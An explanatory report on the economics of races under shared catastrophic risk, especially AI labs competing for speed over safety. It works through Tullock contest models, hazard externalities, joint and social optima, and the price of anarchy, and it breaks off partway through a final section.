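# How far precaution in a race falls short of the social optimum when everyone shares the catastrophe

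## What is a race in which everyone shares the catastrophe?

A race in which everyone shares the catastrophe is a competition where one rival wins the prize, but the risks rivals take to win can bring disaster on all of them and on people who never entered. Most of the writing about such races concerns advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where companies compete to be first and a system that escapes human control could do harm everywhere. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, suggests autonomous weapons, weapons in space and synthetic biology as further cases. Rivals in such a race have reasons to take less precaution than they would all prefer, and economists try to work out how much less. Precaution here means anything that makes disaster less likely but slows a rival down, such as testing, safety research or simply waiting.

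### The contest

Picture three firms developing the same product. The first to bring it to market earns a prize worth 90 (millions, say; the numbers in this example are only for illustration), and the other two earn nothing. Each firm can hurry by spending more or by skipping tests. Economists call such a situation a contest, and to analyse one they need a rule that turns effort into chances of winning. The usual rule comes from a 1980 paper by the economist Gordon Tullock:

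p = own effort ÷ total effort

If each of the three firms puts in 20 units of effort, each wins with probability 20/60, or one third. If one firm raises its effort to 40 while the others stay at 20, its chance rises to 40/80, or one half, and theirs fall to a quarter each. If all three double their effort, each firm's chance stays at one third.

This rule belongs to a family surveyed in Corchón's *The theory of contests*. One variant raises each effort to a power before taking the shares. The power sets how strongly effort affects the odds, and at a power of zero everyone has the same chance of winning. Another variant, the logit rule, bases the odds on the difference between two efforts instead of their ratio. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the logit rule to AI laboratories, using arrival dates instead of effort, so each month of head start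 multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by the same factor.

Suppose a unit of effort costs a unit of money. The standard prediction of how much effort the firms will choose is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no contestant gains by changing its own choice alone. In the example, each firm chooses 20. Each expects to win 30, a third of the prize, and to keep 10 after paying for its effort. If the other two stayed at 20, a firm that went up to 30 would expect to keep about 8.6, and one that cut back to 10 would expect to keep 8. Together the three firms spend 60 to win 90. With n equal rivals and Tullock's rule, Corchón's formulas put total spending at (n − 1)/n of the prize, and Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, cite the same fraction for the classic contest.

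All three firms would do better if they agreed to spend 10 each, since each would still have a one in three chance of winning and would keep 20 on average instead of 10. But if its rivals spend 10 each, a firm does best by spending about 22, which gives it a better than even chance and leaves it about 25 on average. The contest incentive is this private gain from taking winning chances away from rivals, which adds nothing to the firms' combined winnings. Corchón notes that equal contenders are all better off without the contest. This need not hold for unequal ones. If one of two contenders values the prize more than about 2.4 times as highly as the other, it does better in a contest than with an even chance at no cost.

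### The hazard

Each firm pays for its own effort. Nothing guarantees that it also pays for its own risk, and following the risk takes a measure that adds up over time and across firms. The hazard is the rate at which catastrophe strikes, given that it has not struck yet. Summed over time it gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

Gan's example is a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year, which makes H = 0.12 and P about 11 percent. P is below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet. H and P are nearly equal for small risks but diverge for large ones. H can exceed 1, and H = 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If three firms each add 1 percent a month for a year, their hazards sum to 0.36 and the probability is about 30 percent.

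Models differ in where the hazard comes from. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so no new risk arises once both firms stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the risk depends on how far the most advanced firm is ahead of a safety threshold that rises steadily with time, and whatever firms have already built stays dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. Gan includes both a "state hazard", which accrues for every month a model of a given capability is in use, and a "step hazard", which accrues with each gain in capability. Slowing down then means more months of exposure, and it is worthwhile only because safety research accumulates in the meantime. When Gan sets safety learning to zero, neither the racing laboratories nor a common rule would slow development at all. Going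 slower is therefore the same as taking more care only under assumptions about what the extra time achieves.

### When the loss is common

The three-firm example now includes the risk of catastrophe. A firm that tests runs at speed 1 and adds no hazard. A firm that skips tests runs at speed 2 and adds a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year. Tullock's rule determines each firm's chance of winning from the firms' speeds. Running faster costs no money, and a catastrophe destroys the prize no matter which firm would have won it. The table shows what one firm can expect.

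| Rivals that skip tests | Payoff if the firm tests | Payoff if it skips | Chance of catastrophe if it tests | Chance if it skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 39.9 | 0% | 11% |
| 1 | 20.0 | 28.3 | 11% | 21% |
| 2 | 14.2 | 20.9 | 21% | 30% |

A firm gains by skipping the precaution whatever its rivals do. In the only equilibrium, all three firms skip it, which leaves them with a 30 percent chance of disaster and about 21 each. If all three took the precaution, they would have 30 each and no risk.

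In the last row, when the third firm joins the other two in skipping tests, it takes winning chances worth 9.4 from them. It also raises the chance of catastrophe by about 9 percentage points, which lowers the three firms' combined expected prize by 8.0. The firm bears one third of that loss, 2.7, and its rivals bear the other 5.3. Economists use the term externality for an effect on others that the person causing it leaves out of account, and the rivals' loss of 5.3 is the hazard externality. The firm skips the tests because its gain of 9.4 exceeds its own loss of 2.7. Gan's model has the same division in general form, with each of N laboratories counting one Nth of the hazard that its own speed adds.

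Tan points to another difference between a shared catastrophe and the ordinary losses in a race. In earlier models of firms racing to make a risky investment, a firm whose investment fails loses only the money it put in. A rival who waits loses nothing if the leader fails, so waiting works as a hedge. Waiting gives no such protection when the leader's failure ruins everyone. Tan then makes the strong claim that the size of the catastrophe has no deterrent effect at all, because the catastrophe enters every player's payoff identically and so drops out of the comparison between deploying and waiting.

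That conclusion holds only if a firm faces the same danger whether or not it holds back, because a rival will go ahead anyway. Where a firm's own restraint lowers the risk, the size of the disaster matters again. In the example, suppose that a catastrophe would cause each firm a loss of its own on top of the prize. If that loss exceeded about 88, nearly as much as the prize, every firm would test no matter what the others did. Tan reports a result of this type by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who model the choice before a race begins and find that mutual restraint can hold once the cost of catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. The disagreement is largely about whether the rival will advance regardless or could still be influenced by restraint.

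### How the idea developed

The mathematics of contests grew out of the study of rent seeking, which means spending resources to capture an existing gain, such as a monopoly or a favourable law, without producing anything. Corchón traces the field to Tullock's papers of 1967 and 1980 and to Anne Krueger (1974). Writers had commonly assumed that rivals spend the full value of the prize. Tullock objected in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (reprinted in 2001) that this was "not necessarily true", because average and marginal cost can differ.

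Patent-race models came next. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled firms that invest in research to be first with an invention. Each firm's investment determines its rate of success per unit of time, so the model already has a hazard rate, but for a welcome event. In the formula given in the course notes *Loury (1979)* (2010), a firm's probability of having won by a given date is its share of all the firms' rates, times the probability that any firm has succeeded by then. The share follows Tullock's rule, and the second factor adds time. Loury also examined the welfare effects of the resulting equilibria. The waste in this literature consists of money and duplicated effort, and Fudenberg and Koh identify the lack of a common disaster hazard as the difference between these models and their own.

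Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, added the disaster to the race model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each has a reason to skimp on safety in order to finish first. A version with the same title appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. In the model, each team chooses its level of precaution once, so no team can watch a rival and respond.

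Not many economists studied the subject until 2025 and 2026, by which time the heads of AI companies were describing the problem themselves. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he would probably advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The new papers model firms' choices over time, with a continuing risk of catastrophe, and examine how fast or how far the rivals will push. They are working papers, and any numbers they give for AI are based on assumed risks, not observed catastrophes.

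### Contestants and outsiders

The outcome of such a race affects three groups. The winner takes the prize if no catastrophe occurs. The losing contestants ran the same risks and end up with less. A losing laboratory in Gan's model keeps the rest of its business, so it has more reason to fear a catastrophe than the runner-up in Tan's model, which gets roughly nothing. The third group is outsiders, including customers, citizens of countries with no firm in the race, and people not yet born. They make no choices in the race, but the catastrophe hits them too.

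Most of the payoffs leave out people outside the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a disaster affects a firm only by ending its profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms counted any of the social losses as their own. Gan says that the best common speed for the laboratories is not the social optimum, because it leaves out consumers' gains and losses beyond the laboratories' own stakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the same omission as a market failure. Many harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little reason to invest in preventing them, and a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one.

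The rivals' equilibrium can therefore be compared with two standards. The contestants' joint optimum is the level of risk that gives the contestants the largest total payoff, and the social optimum is the level a planner would choose after counting everyone's gains and losses. Economists often express the equilibrium's shortfall from such a standard as a ratio of welfare, called the price of anarchy, but other measures can give very different impressions of the same race.

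In the example so far, testing is best both for the firms together and for everyone else. These two standards differ once speed has some value of its own. Suppose that skipping the tests lets a product launch a year sooner, and that this raises the prize from 90 to 135 if all three firms skip them. With a 30 percent chance of losing everything, the firms can together expect about 94, against 90 if they all test. If offered the choice between all testing and all skipping, they would agree to skip, and no firm would be cheating on the others. Leaving aside any benefit that outsiders get from the earlier launch, a planner would choose testing if a catastrophe caused outsiders a loss of more than about 14, a tenth of the prize.

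## How much risk would a planner accept, and how much do rivals take?

The firms in the three-firm example could only test or skip tests, but real contestants can go a little faster or slower. A model that allows for this can be solved for the exact risk that rivals take, the risk that would be best for them as a group, and the risk that a planner would choose. The small model below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. Gan's model of AI laboratories has a similar structure, with values fitted to a scenario about frontier AI.

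### The parts of the model

There are n contestants, and contestant i picks a speed x_i. The speeds add up to X. The probability of catastrophe R rises in proportion to total speed:

R = hX

Here h is the risk that each unit of speed adds. Strictly, hX is the cumulative hazard, which approximates the probability of catastrophe when risks are small. Precaution here means going slower, which the model assumes always makes the race safer.

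Contestant i's payoff is

v·x_i/X + (B/n)·ln x_i − R·L

The first part is the prize v times the chance of winning it under Tullock's rule. The second is a gain from speed that doesn't depend on beating rivals, such as earlier sales. Because of the natural logarithm (ln), each doubling of speed is worth the same amount. Dividing B by n keeps the contestants' total gain from speed the same however many there are. The last part is the contestant's own loss L in a catastrophe, times the probability of one. Every contestant loses L, whoever caused the catastrophe.

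Outsiders make no choices. If all contestants run at the same speed x, outsiders gain G·ln x, for instance because useful products arrive sooner. In a catastrophe, they lose K in total.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of contestants | 3 |
| v | Prize for the winner | 12 |
| B | Contestants' combined value of speed itself | 3 |
| L | Loss to each contestant in a catastrophe | 100 |
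| K | Combined loss to outsiders in a catastrophe | 700 |
| G | Outsiders' value of speed | 0 |
| h | Risk added by each unit of speed | 0.001 |

A catastrophe in the baseline causes a total loss of 1,000, of which the contestants bear 300. The baseline also sets G at zero, so outsiders gain nothing from a faster race, which biases it towards caution.

### What rivals choose separately

Suppose a contestant considers going slightly faster while its rivals stay at their current speeds. Three things change:

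- Its chance of winning rises. Its own speed appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction x_i/X, and the slope of that fraction is (X − x_i)/X². The gain per unit of speed is therefore v(X − x_i)/X².
- Its private value of speed rises by B/(n·x_i), since the slope of ln x is 1/x.
- The probability of catastrophe rises by h, which costs the contestant hL.

It pays to speed up as long as the two gains exceed the cost. The contestant stops where they are equal, a point that economists call the first-order condition:

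v(X − x_i)/X² + B/(n·x_i) = hL

For a given total X, the left side falls as x_i rises, and the right side is the same for every contestant. Only one speed can satisfy the condition, so in equilibrium all contestants run equally fast. Replacing x_i with the common speed x, and X with nx, gives

(n − 1)v/(n²x) + B/(nx) = hL

Now multiply both sides by nx. On the right, hnx is total speed times h, which is R:

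(n − 1)v/n + B = RL

Dividing by L gives the equilibrium risk:

R = [nB + (n − 1)v]/(nL)

With the baseline values this is (9 + 24)/300, or 11 percent. Total speed is 110, and each contestant runs at about 37.

At that point each contestant can expect 4 from the prize (a third of 12) and a loss of 11 from catastrophe. A contestant that halves its speed alone still ends up about 0.5 worse off, because it saves 1.8 in expected loss but gives up 1.6 of expected prize and 0.7 of private value. If all three halve their speeds, each saves 5.5 and gives up only the 0.7 of private value.

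Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, using a richer model in which firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) divide scarce resources between speed and safety. AGI means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or beyond the human level. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains why in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the University of Chicago's account of the paper for general readers. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

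Unlike in Tan's model, a contestant's own loss reduces the risk it takes, because the equilibrium formula contains L. Doubling L to 200 would cut the equilibrium risk to 5.5 percent.

The formula does not include h, the risk of each unit of speed. If safety researchers halved h, the contestants would double their speeds and the risk would return to 11 percent. This complete offset comes from the logarithm. In Gan's model, racing laboratories also speed up when safety research becomes more productive, but this cancels only about a quarter to a third of the safety gain.

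The outsiders' terms, K and G, are missing too, so the contestants would run at the same speed if the public stood to lose 7,000 instead of 700. The same thing happens in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022), which models scientists competing for research money. Any benefit or cost to society from the scientists' effort changes which funding system is best, but not how hard they work for a given grant.

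### What they would choose together

For the contestants' joint optimum, add up the payoffs when everyone runs at the same speed x. One of the contestants always wins the prize, so the prize adds v to the total at any speed. The total is

v + B·ln x − nRL

If everyone goes slightly faster, the group gains B/x. Total speed rises by n units for each unit of x, so risk rises by hn, and the n contestants together lose nL in a catastrophe. The best common speed is where

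B/x = hn·nL

Multiplying by x and putting R in place of hnx gives B = nRL, so the contestants' joint optimum is

R = B/(nL)

In the baseline, the planner would accept a risk of 3/300, or 1 percent, which is an eleventh of the risk the rivals take. Since risk is proportional to speed, the contestants would also run at an eleventh of the speed. Each would still have a one in three chance of the prize. Each would give up 2.4 of private value but reduce its expected loss by 10, leaving it 7.6 better off.

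An agreement to run at that speed would not hold without enforcement. If two contestants kept to it, the third would do best by running about eight and a half times as fast as agreed. It would then have an 81 percent chance of winning and would gain about 5.4, even after allowing for the extra danger to itself.

Writers sometimes use "social" for different standards. Tan compares the race with the choice of a "social planner" who counts only the two players, and puts the social cost of ruin at twice one player's loss (nL with n = 2 and K = 0). This report calls that a joint optimum, as it does the common rule in Gan's model. Tan concludes that players deploy too early even when each fully accounts for its own loss. A planner who also counted people outside the race would add their losses to the cost of ruin.

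### What a planner would choose

The planner adds the outsiders' gain G·ln x and their expected loss RK to the contestants' total:

v + (B + G)·ln x − R(nL + K)

A little more speed for everyone now brings a gain of (B + G)/x and costs hn(nL + K). Setting these equal and multiplying by x gives

B + G = R(nL + K)

so the social optimum is

R = (B + G)/(nL + K)

With the baseline values this is 3/1,000, or 0.3 percent.

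The contestants would not agree to a 0.3 percent risk even if they could write a perfectly enforceable contract. Going from 1 percent to 0.3 percent would reduce their combined private value by 3.6 and their expected loss by 2.1, leaving them 1.5 worse off as a group. Outsiders would gain 4.9. An agreement among the contestants can bring the risk from 11 percent down to 1 percent, but getting to 0.3 percent requires someone to act for the outsiders, for example by making the contestants pay for the harm through taxes or liability.

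That last step depends on outsiders gaining little from speed. If G were 7 instead of 0, outsiders would get 70 percent of the value of speed and bear 70 percent of the loss, so the planner and the contestants as a group would both choose a 1 percent risk. If G were higher, the planner would want the contestants to go faster than they would choose together. At G = 107 the planner would choose 11 percent, the same risk the rivals take, although the contestants would still wish they could slow the race down.

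So the claim that rivals take more risk than they would choose together doesn't depend on any assumption about outsiders. But to show that they take more than society should accept, we have to estimate both what the public gains from getting the technology sooner and what it stands to lose.

### Splitting the ratio

In the baseline the rivals take about 37 times as much risk as the planner would. Dividing the formula for the equilibrium by the formula for the social optimum splits this number into two factors:

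equilibrium ÷ social optimum = [n + (n − 1)v/B] × [1 + K/(nL)]/[1 + G/B]

The first factor is the ratio of equilibrium risk to the contestants' joint optimum, which is 11 in the baseline. Of this, 3 comes from the hazard externality among the rivals, since each of the three contestants counts only its own third of their combined loss. The other 8 comes from the contest incentive, which is larger when the prize is large compared with the value of speed for its own sake and when there are more rivals to take winning chances from.

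The contest incentive is only one of two reasons the risk is eight times higher. The table shows the equilibrium risk when one or both are absent.

| | Speed improves the odds of winning | A lottery awards the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Each contestant counts only its own loss | 11% | 3% |
| Each contestant counts all contestants' losses | 3.7% | 1% |

The hazard externality triples the risk and the contest multiplies it by about 3.7, so either one alone raises it from 1 percent to between 3 and 4 percent. Together they raise it to 11 percent, because their effects multiply. A contestant who ignores two thirds of the damage in effect gives the prize three times as much weight, relative to the damage, as one who counts all of it.

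The second factor is the ratio of the joint optimum to the social optimum, about 3.3 in the baseline. K/(nL), here 700/300, is the outsiders' loss per unit of loss to the contestants. The factor grows as more of the damage falls outside the race and shrinks as outsiders gain more from speed. It drops below 1 when the outsiders' share of the gains exceeds their share of the losses.

The effect of a single decision shows where the 37 comes from. If one contestant in the equilibrium speeds up by 1 percent, the total expected loss from catastrophe rises by 0.37. The contestant bears 0.04 of this, its two rivals together bear 0.07, and outsiders bear 0.26, so the contestant takes into account only about a tenth of the damage. It also gains about 0.03 in expected prize, and its rivals lose the same amount.

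### Why the planner accepts any risk at all

A planner who weighs a loss of 1,000 from catastrophe against gains of a few units still accepts a 0.3 percent risk instead of zero. In the formulas, this is because the benefit of speed is logarithmic. At very low speeds, going slightly faster adds a great deal of benefit and almost no danger, so zero speed is never best. Outside the formulas, the reason is that having a new technology, and having it sooner, may be valuable.

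In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones works out how much risk a society should run for the sake of growth. In his model, a single planner with no rivals decides how long to use a dangerous AI. Suppose that each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000, roughly six times a person's annual consumption of $40,000. The expected loss from another year of use is then 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10 percent gain, so the planner continues. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption, and the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption.

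How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. At 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit, however much consumption grows.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
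|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

If the danger is 2 percent a year instead of 1, a year of use does harm worth 12 percent of consumption and brings a gain of only 10 percent, so the planner never starts, whichever coefficient applies. Jones stresses that he made up both danger levels for illustration. The exercise gives a wide range of answers, and an 11 percent risk would lie well inside it.

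Longer lives would make a planner accept more risk. In a second model, Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking in a one-off gamble. With a coefficient of 2 and growth of 10 percent a year, that risk is 4.9 percent. It rises to 29 percent if the AI also halves the death rate from other causes, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100. Years of life gained and years of life lost to extinction are in the same units, so the benefit does not fade as people get richer.

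Population size cancels out of Jones's first calculation because everyone who could die in the catastrophe would also enjoy the growth. It also cancels out in the running model when G is 7 and outsiders share equally in the gains and losses. A social optimum as low as 0.3 percent comes partly from assuming that outsiders do not share equally.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the best level of risk for the group is zero. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams. Taking risks doesn't benefit the group, because some team always finishes and no one gains from finishing sooner. If every team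 chose full safety, the most capable one would win and there would be no disaster.

Separately, though, the teams choose less than full safety. Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s·e, so the gain is ε·s·e/μ. The team also makes disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one time in n, and that costs ε/n. The two balance at s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is

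1 − μ/(en)

With three teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the teams accept a two in three chance of disaster, though as a group they would lose nothing by reducing it to zero. If capability matters enough that μ is at least en, they all choose full safety, as a planner would.

The same happens in the running model if speed has no value of its own (B = G = 0). The contestants' joint optimum and the social optimum are then both zero risk, but the rivals still take a risk of (n − 1)v/(nL), or 8 percent. The ratio of equilibrium to optimum is infinite, however small the danger. A large ratio can therefore arise because a planner has almost nothing to gain from speed, so the ratio alone is a poor measure of how dangerous the race is.

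### Where the model is too simple

The running model assumes identical contestants, but real contestants differ, and some may not compete at all. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the equilibrium of a Tullock contest for any set of valuations, and its formulas apply to the running model when speed has no value of its own. If all three contestants value the prize at 12, the risk is 8 percent, as above. If one values it at only 4, that one stays out and the other two produce a risk of 6 percent, so counting all three would overstate the competition.

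The shortcut R = hX also leaves out an effect of large risks. If a catastrophe is already likely, one contestant's extra speed adds less to the probability, since the disaster would often have happened anyway. Restraint by one contestant therefore reduces the risk by less, so each has less reason to hold back. The effect is modest at the baseline, where using the exact formula for the probability raises the equilibrium risk from 11 to about 11.7 percent. For risks as high as the 75 percent in Gan's scenario, the shortcut is useless.

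In the running model, each contestant's loss L is fixed at 100, however much it has won. In Gan's model and the two-firm model of *Racing to Ruin*, a catastrophe instead wipes out whatever the firms would have earned, so a larger prize also means more to lose. If a catastrophe in the running model also destroyed the prize, the equilibrium risk would be 9.8 percent instead of 11 percent. The difference is small because the prize is small relative to L, but it would matter much more if the prize were very large.

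The assumption that matters most is that every contestant's speed adds to the risk. Armstrong and colleagues count only the risk from the winner's AI, and in *Racing to Ruin* only the leading firm's technology creates risk. Suppose that the risk in the running model depended only on the fastest contestant, at a rate that gave the same risk as before when all three ran at the same speed. The joint optimum would still be 1 percent. But a contestant who slowed down alone would lose some of its chance of winning without reducing the risk, because the other two would still be at the front. A contestant who pulled ahead would raise the risk by three times as much as before. The model would therefore no longer predict a single level of risk. The three could stay at any common speed that carried a risk of 3.7 percent or more, up to near-certain disaster, and each would be doing the best it could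 given the others' speeds. Similarly, Fudenberg and Koh find that once the risk is high compared with the profit from going further, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too.

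## How should the gap be measured?

In the baseline of the running model, the rivals take a risk of 11 percent and a planner would choose 0.3 percent. The simplest measures of this gap are the ratio of the two risks, about 37, and the difference between them, 10.7 percentage points. Two other measures are the welfare everyone loses from the extra risk and the price of anarchy, which is total welfare at the social optimum divided by total welfare in equilibrium. Which of two races looks worse can depend on the measure, and in some races the price of anarchy is not a usable number.

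### Ratio and difference

Suppose a catastrophe did a thousand times as much damage to everyone, so that L is 100,000 and K is 700,000. By the formulas for the running model, both risks fall by a factor of a thousand, to 0.011 percent for the rivals and 0.0003 percent for the planner. The ratio is still 37, but the difference shrinks to about a hundredth of a percentage point.

The smaller difference does not show that the race has become less harmful, because each hundredth of a point now represents much more damage. The ratio, by contrast, can overstate the harm, since it would also be 37 if the worst outcome were a few bankrupt firms. The harm is the extra risk multiplied by the damage, minus whatever people gain from the extra speed.

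### The welfare lost

In the running model, total welfare when everyone runs at speed x is v + (B + G)·ln x − R(nL + K). Only the last two terms differ between the equilibrium and the social optimum. ρ denotes the ratio of the two risks.

- At the social optimum, the expected damage R(nL + K) equals B + G. In equilibrium the risk is ρ times as high, so the expected damage is ρ(B + G). The increase is (B + G)(ρ − 1).
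- Risk is proportional to speed, so the contestants also run ρ times as fast. This raises the value of speed by (B + G)·ln ρ.

Subtracting the gain from the damage gives

welfare lost = (B + G)(ρ − 1 − ln ρ)

In the baseline, expected damage rises from 3 to 110, while the extra speed is worth 10.8. The net loss is about 96, or eight times the prize of 12. Outsiders bear 75 of it and the contestants bear 21.

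If the catastrophe did a thousand times as much damage, the loss would still be 96, because the formula contains only B, G and ρ, none of which would change. The contestants would cut their risk by the same factor, so the expected damage would stay the same.

Small departures from the optimum cause only small losses. In the baseline, taking twice the planner's risk loses about 0.9, and taking half of it loses about 0.6, since too much caution is also a mistake. At ten times the planner's risk the loss is 20, and beyond that it rises almost in proportion to ρ.

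### Why the loss can exceed the prize

Rivals in an ordinary contest cannot, on average, waste more than the prize. The three firms that competed for 90 spent 60, or (n − 1)/n of the prize. Deng, Gafni and colleagues (2021) explain in *From Monopoly to Competition* that a contestant can always make no effort, which guarantees it a payoff of at least zero. Since no contestant expects less than zero, their expected combined spending cannot exceed the prize. In an all-pay auction, where the highest effort wins for certain, rivals spend as much as the prize is worth on average.

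A shared catastrophe removes that guarantee. If speed has no value of its own in the baseline (B = G = 0), the equilibrium risk is 8 percent. Each contestant then expects 4 from the prize and a loss of 8 from catastrophe, for a net payoff of −4. If it quit, it would give up the 4 and still face a 5.3 percent risk from the other two, for a payoff of −5.3. So it stays, even though it would be better off if there were no race.

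The contestants together lose 24 from this race, twice the prize. In general they lose (n − 1)v, which is n times the waste in an ordinary contest, because each contestant bears only one nth of the damage its speed does to the group. Outsiders' losses raise the total in this example to 80.

### Where the price of anarchy comes from

In *Worst-case equilibria*, the computer scientists Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) proposed a measure of how much performance a network loses when its users act selfishly and without coordination. They divided the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium by the lowest possible cost and called the result the coordination ratio. In the 2009 journal version, they renamed it the price of anarchy, a term Papadimitriou had introduced in 2001.

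In Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's simplest case, two users each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links, and the delay on a link equals its traffic. If the users coordinate, they take separate links, and the busier link carries 1 unit. If each tosses a coin, neither can do better by changing its own choice, so this too is an equilibrium. Half the time they land on the same link, which then carries 2 units, so the busier link carries 1.5 on average. The ratio of this average to the coordinated load is 3/2, and they prove that it is never higher on two identical links, however many users there are.

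Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou compared the optimum with the worst equilibrium because they wanted to measure what a system loses when people don't coordinate on the best one. Earlier work had used the best equilibrium, which makes sense if people can coordinate on it.

When people measure welfare instead of cost, they usually put the optimum in the numerator, so that the ratio is still at least 1. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) points out that not everyone follows this convention. The same gap can therefore be reported as either 4/3 or 3/4.

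The best-known three-quarters result concerns a rule identical to Tullock's. In *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004) study users who bid for the capacity of a network link, where each user's share of the capacity equals its share of the total bids. They prove that the users' total utility in equilibrium is at least three quarters of the maximum. In the worst case, one user values the whole link at 1 and a very large number of others each value it at about one half. Total utility is highest, at 1, if the first user gets the whole link. But bidding more raises the price that user pays for every unit, so it bids less and gets half of the link. The others get the rest, which is worth a quarter to them, so the total is three quarters.

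This bound shows that Tullock's rule is not a bad way to divide a resource, but it does not show that races waste little. Johari and Tsitsiklis treat bids as payments to whoever manages the link, so they do not subtract them from welfare. In the three-firm contest for 90, every firm values the prize equally, so total welfare does not depend on who wins. If the 60 the firms spend went to someone else as a payment, nothing would be wasted and the price of anarchy would be 1. If the race uses up the 60, welfare is 30 and the price of anarchy is 3. For equal rivals in an ordinary Tullock contest whose effort is pure waste, the price of anarchy always equals n, the number of rivals.

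The price of stability compares the optimum with the best equilibrium instead of the worst. In *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues describe k users who all want to connect the same two points. They can use a link that costs 1 or a link that costs k, and the users of a link split its cost equally. If everyone is on the expensive link, each pays 1. Moving alone to the cheap link would also cost 1, so nobody has a reason to move. The price of anarchy is therefore k. Everyone using the cheap link is also an equilibrium, and it is the optimum, so the price of stability is 1.

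Anshelevich and colleagues describe the best equilibrium as the best solution someone could propose without any user defecting from it. The price of stability is therefore the natural measure for a body that can recommend a standard but cannot enforce it. The running model has only one equilibrium, so the price of stability and the price of anarchy would be equal there if they were meaningful. They can differ in games with several equilibria, as when only the fastest contestant creates risk.

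### A race in which the price of anarchy works

The price of anarchy makes sense in a race if a catastrophe destroys the prize and does no other harm. Suppose that contestant i's payoff is

e^(−aX)·v·X^β·x_i/X

The first factor is the probability that no catastrophe happens, with cumulative hazard aX, where X is total speed. The prize v·X^β grows with X, and β sets how strongly. At β = 0.5, doubling everyone's speed raises the prize by about 41 percent. The last factor is Tullock's rule. No payoff can fall below zero. There are no outsiders, so the contestants' joint optimum is also the social optimum.

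The payoff is largest where its logarithm is largest, and a contestant that goes slightly faster changes the logarithm by

−a + (β − 1)/X + 1/x_i

With n equal contestants, 1/x_i is n/X. Setting the expression to zero gives an equilibrium hazard of aX = n − 1 + β. A planner maximises e^(−aX)·v·X^β, which gives a hazard of β. Dividing the planner's welfare by the welfare in equilibrium gives

price of anarchy = e^(n−1)·(β/(n − 1 + β))^β

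The table shows the results at β = 0.5.

| | Cumulative hazard | Chance of catastrophe | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.5 | 39% | |
| 2 contestants | 1.5 | 78% | 1.57 |
| 3 contestants | 2.5 | 92% | 3.30 |
| 5 contestants | 4.5 | 99% | 18.2 |

With three contestants, the prize is √5 (about 2.2) times as large as the planner's, but the chance of surviving to collect it is about 7.4 times smaller, so the expected prize is about 3.3 times smaller. The risks are extreme because only the prize is at stake, which is also why even the planner accepts a 39 percent chance of catastrophe.

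The price of anarchy here does not depend on v, so it is the same for a race for millions as for a race for billions. Frankel and Kartik get a similar result for signalling, where people take costly actions to prove their quality. Under common assumptions, the share of the benefit lost to these actions, which they liken to the price of anarchy, does not depend on the stakes. Such measures allow comparisons between races of different sizes, but calculating the total loss from a race also requires knowing its size.

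The table also shows why comparing probabilities is a poor guide when risks are high. Going from three contestants to five raises the chance of catastrophe by only 7 points, but it cuts the chance of survival from 8 percent to 1 percent and raises the price of anarchy more than fivefold. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the ratio of the rivals' probability to the planner's can never go above about 2.5 in this example. The ratio of hazards has no ceiling and rises from 3 to 5 to 9.

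### Where the price of anarchy breaks down

Now suppose that speed has no value to society (β = 0) and that each contestant also loses L in a catastrophe. Its payoff is

e^(−aX)·v·x_i/X − (1 − e^(−aX))·L

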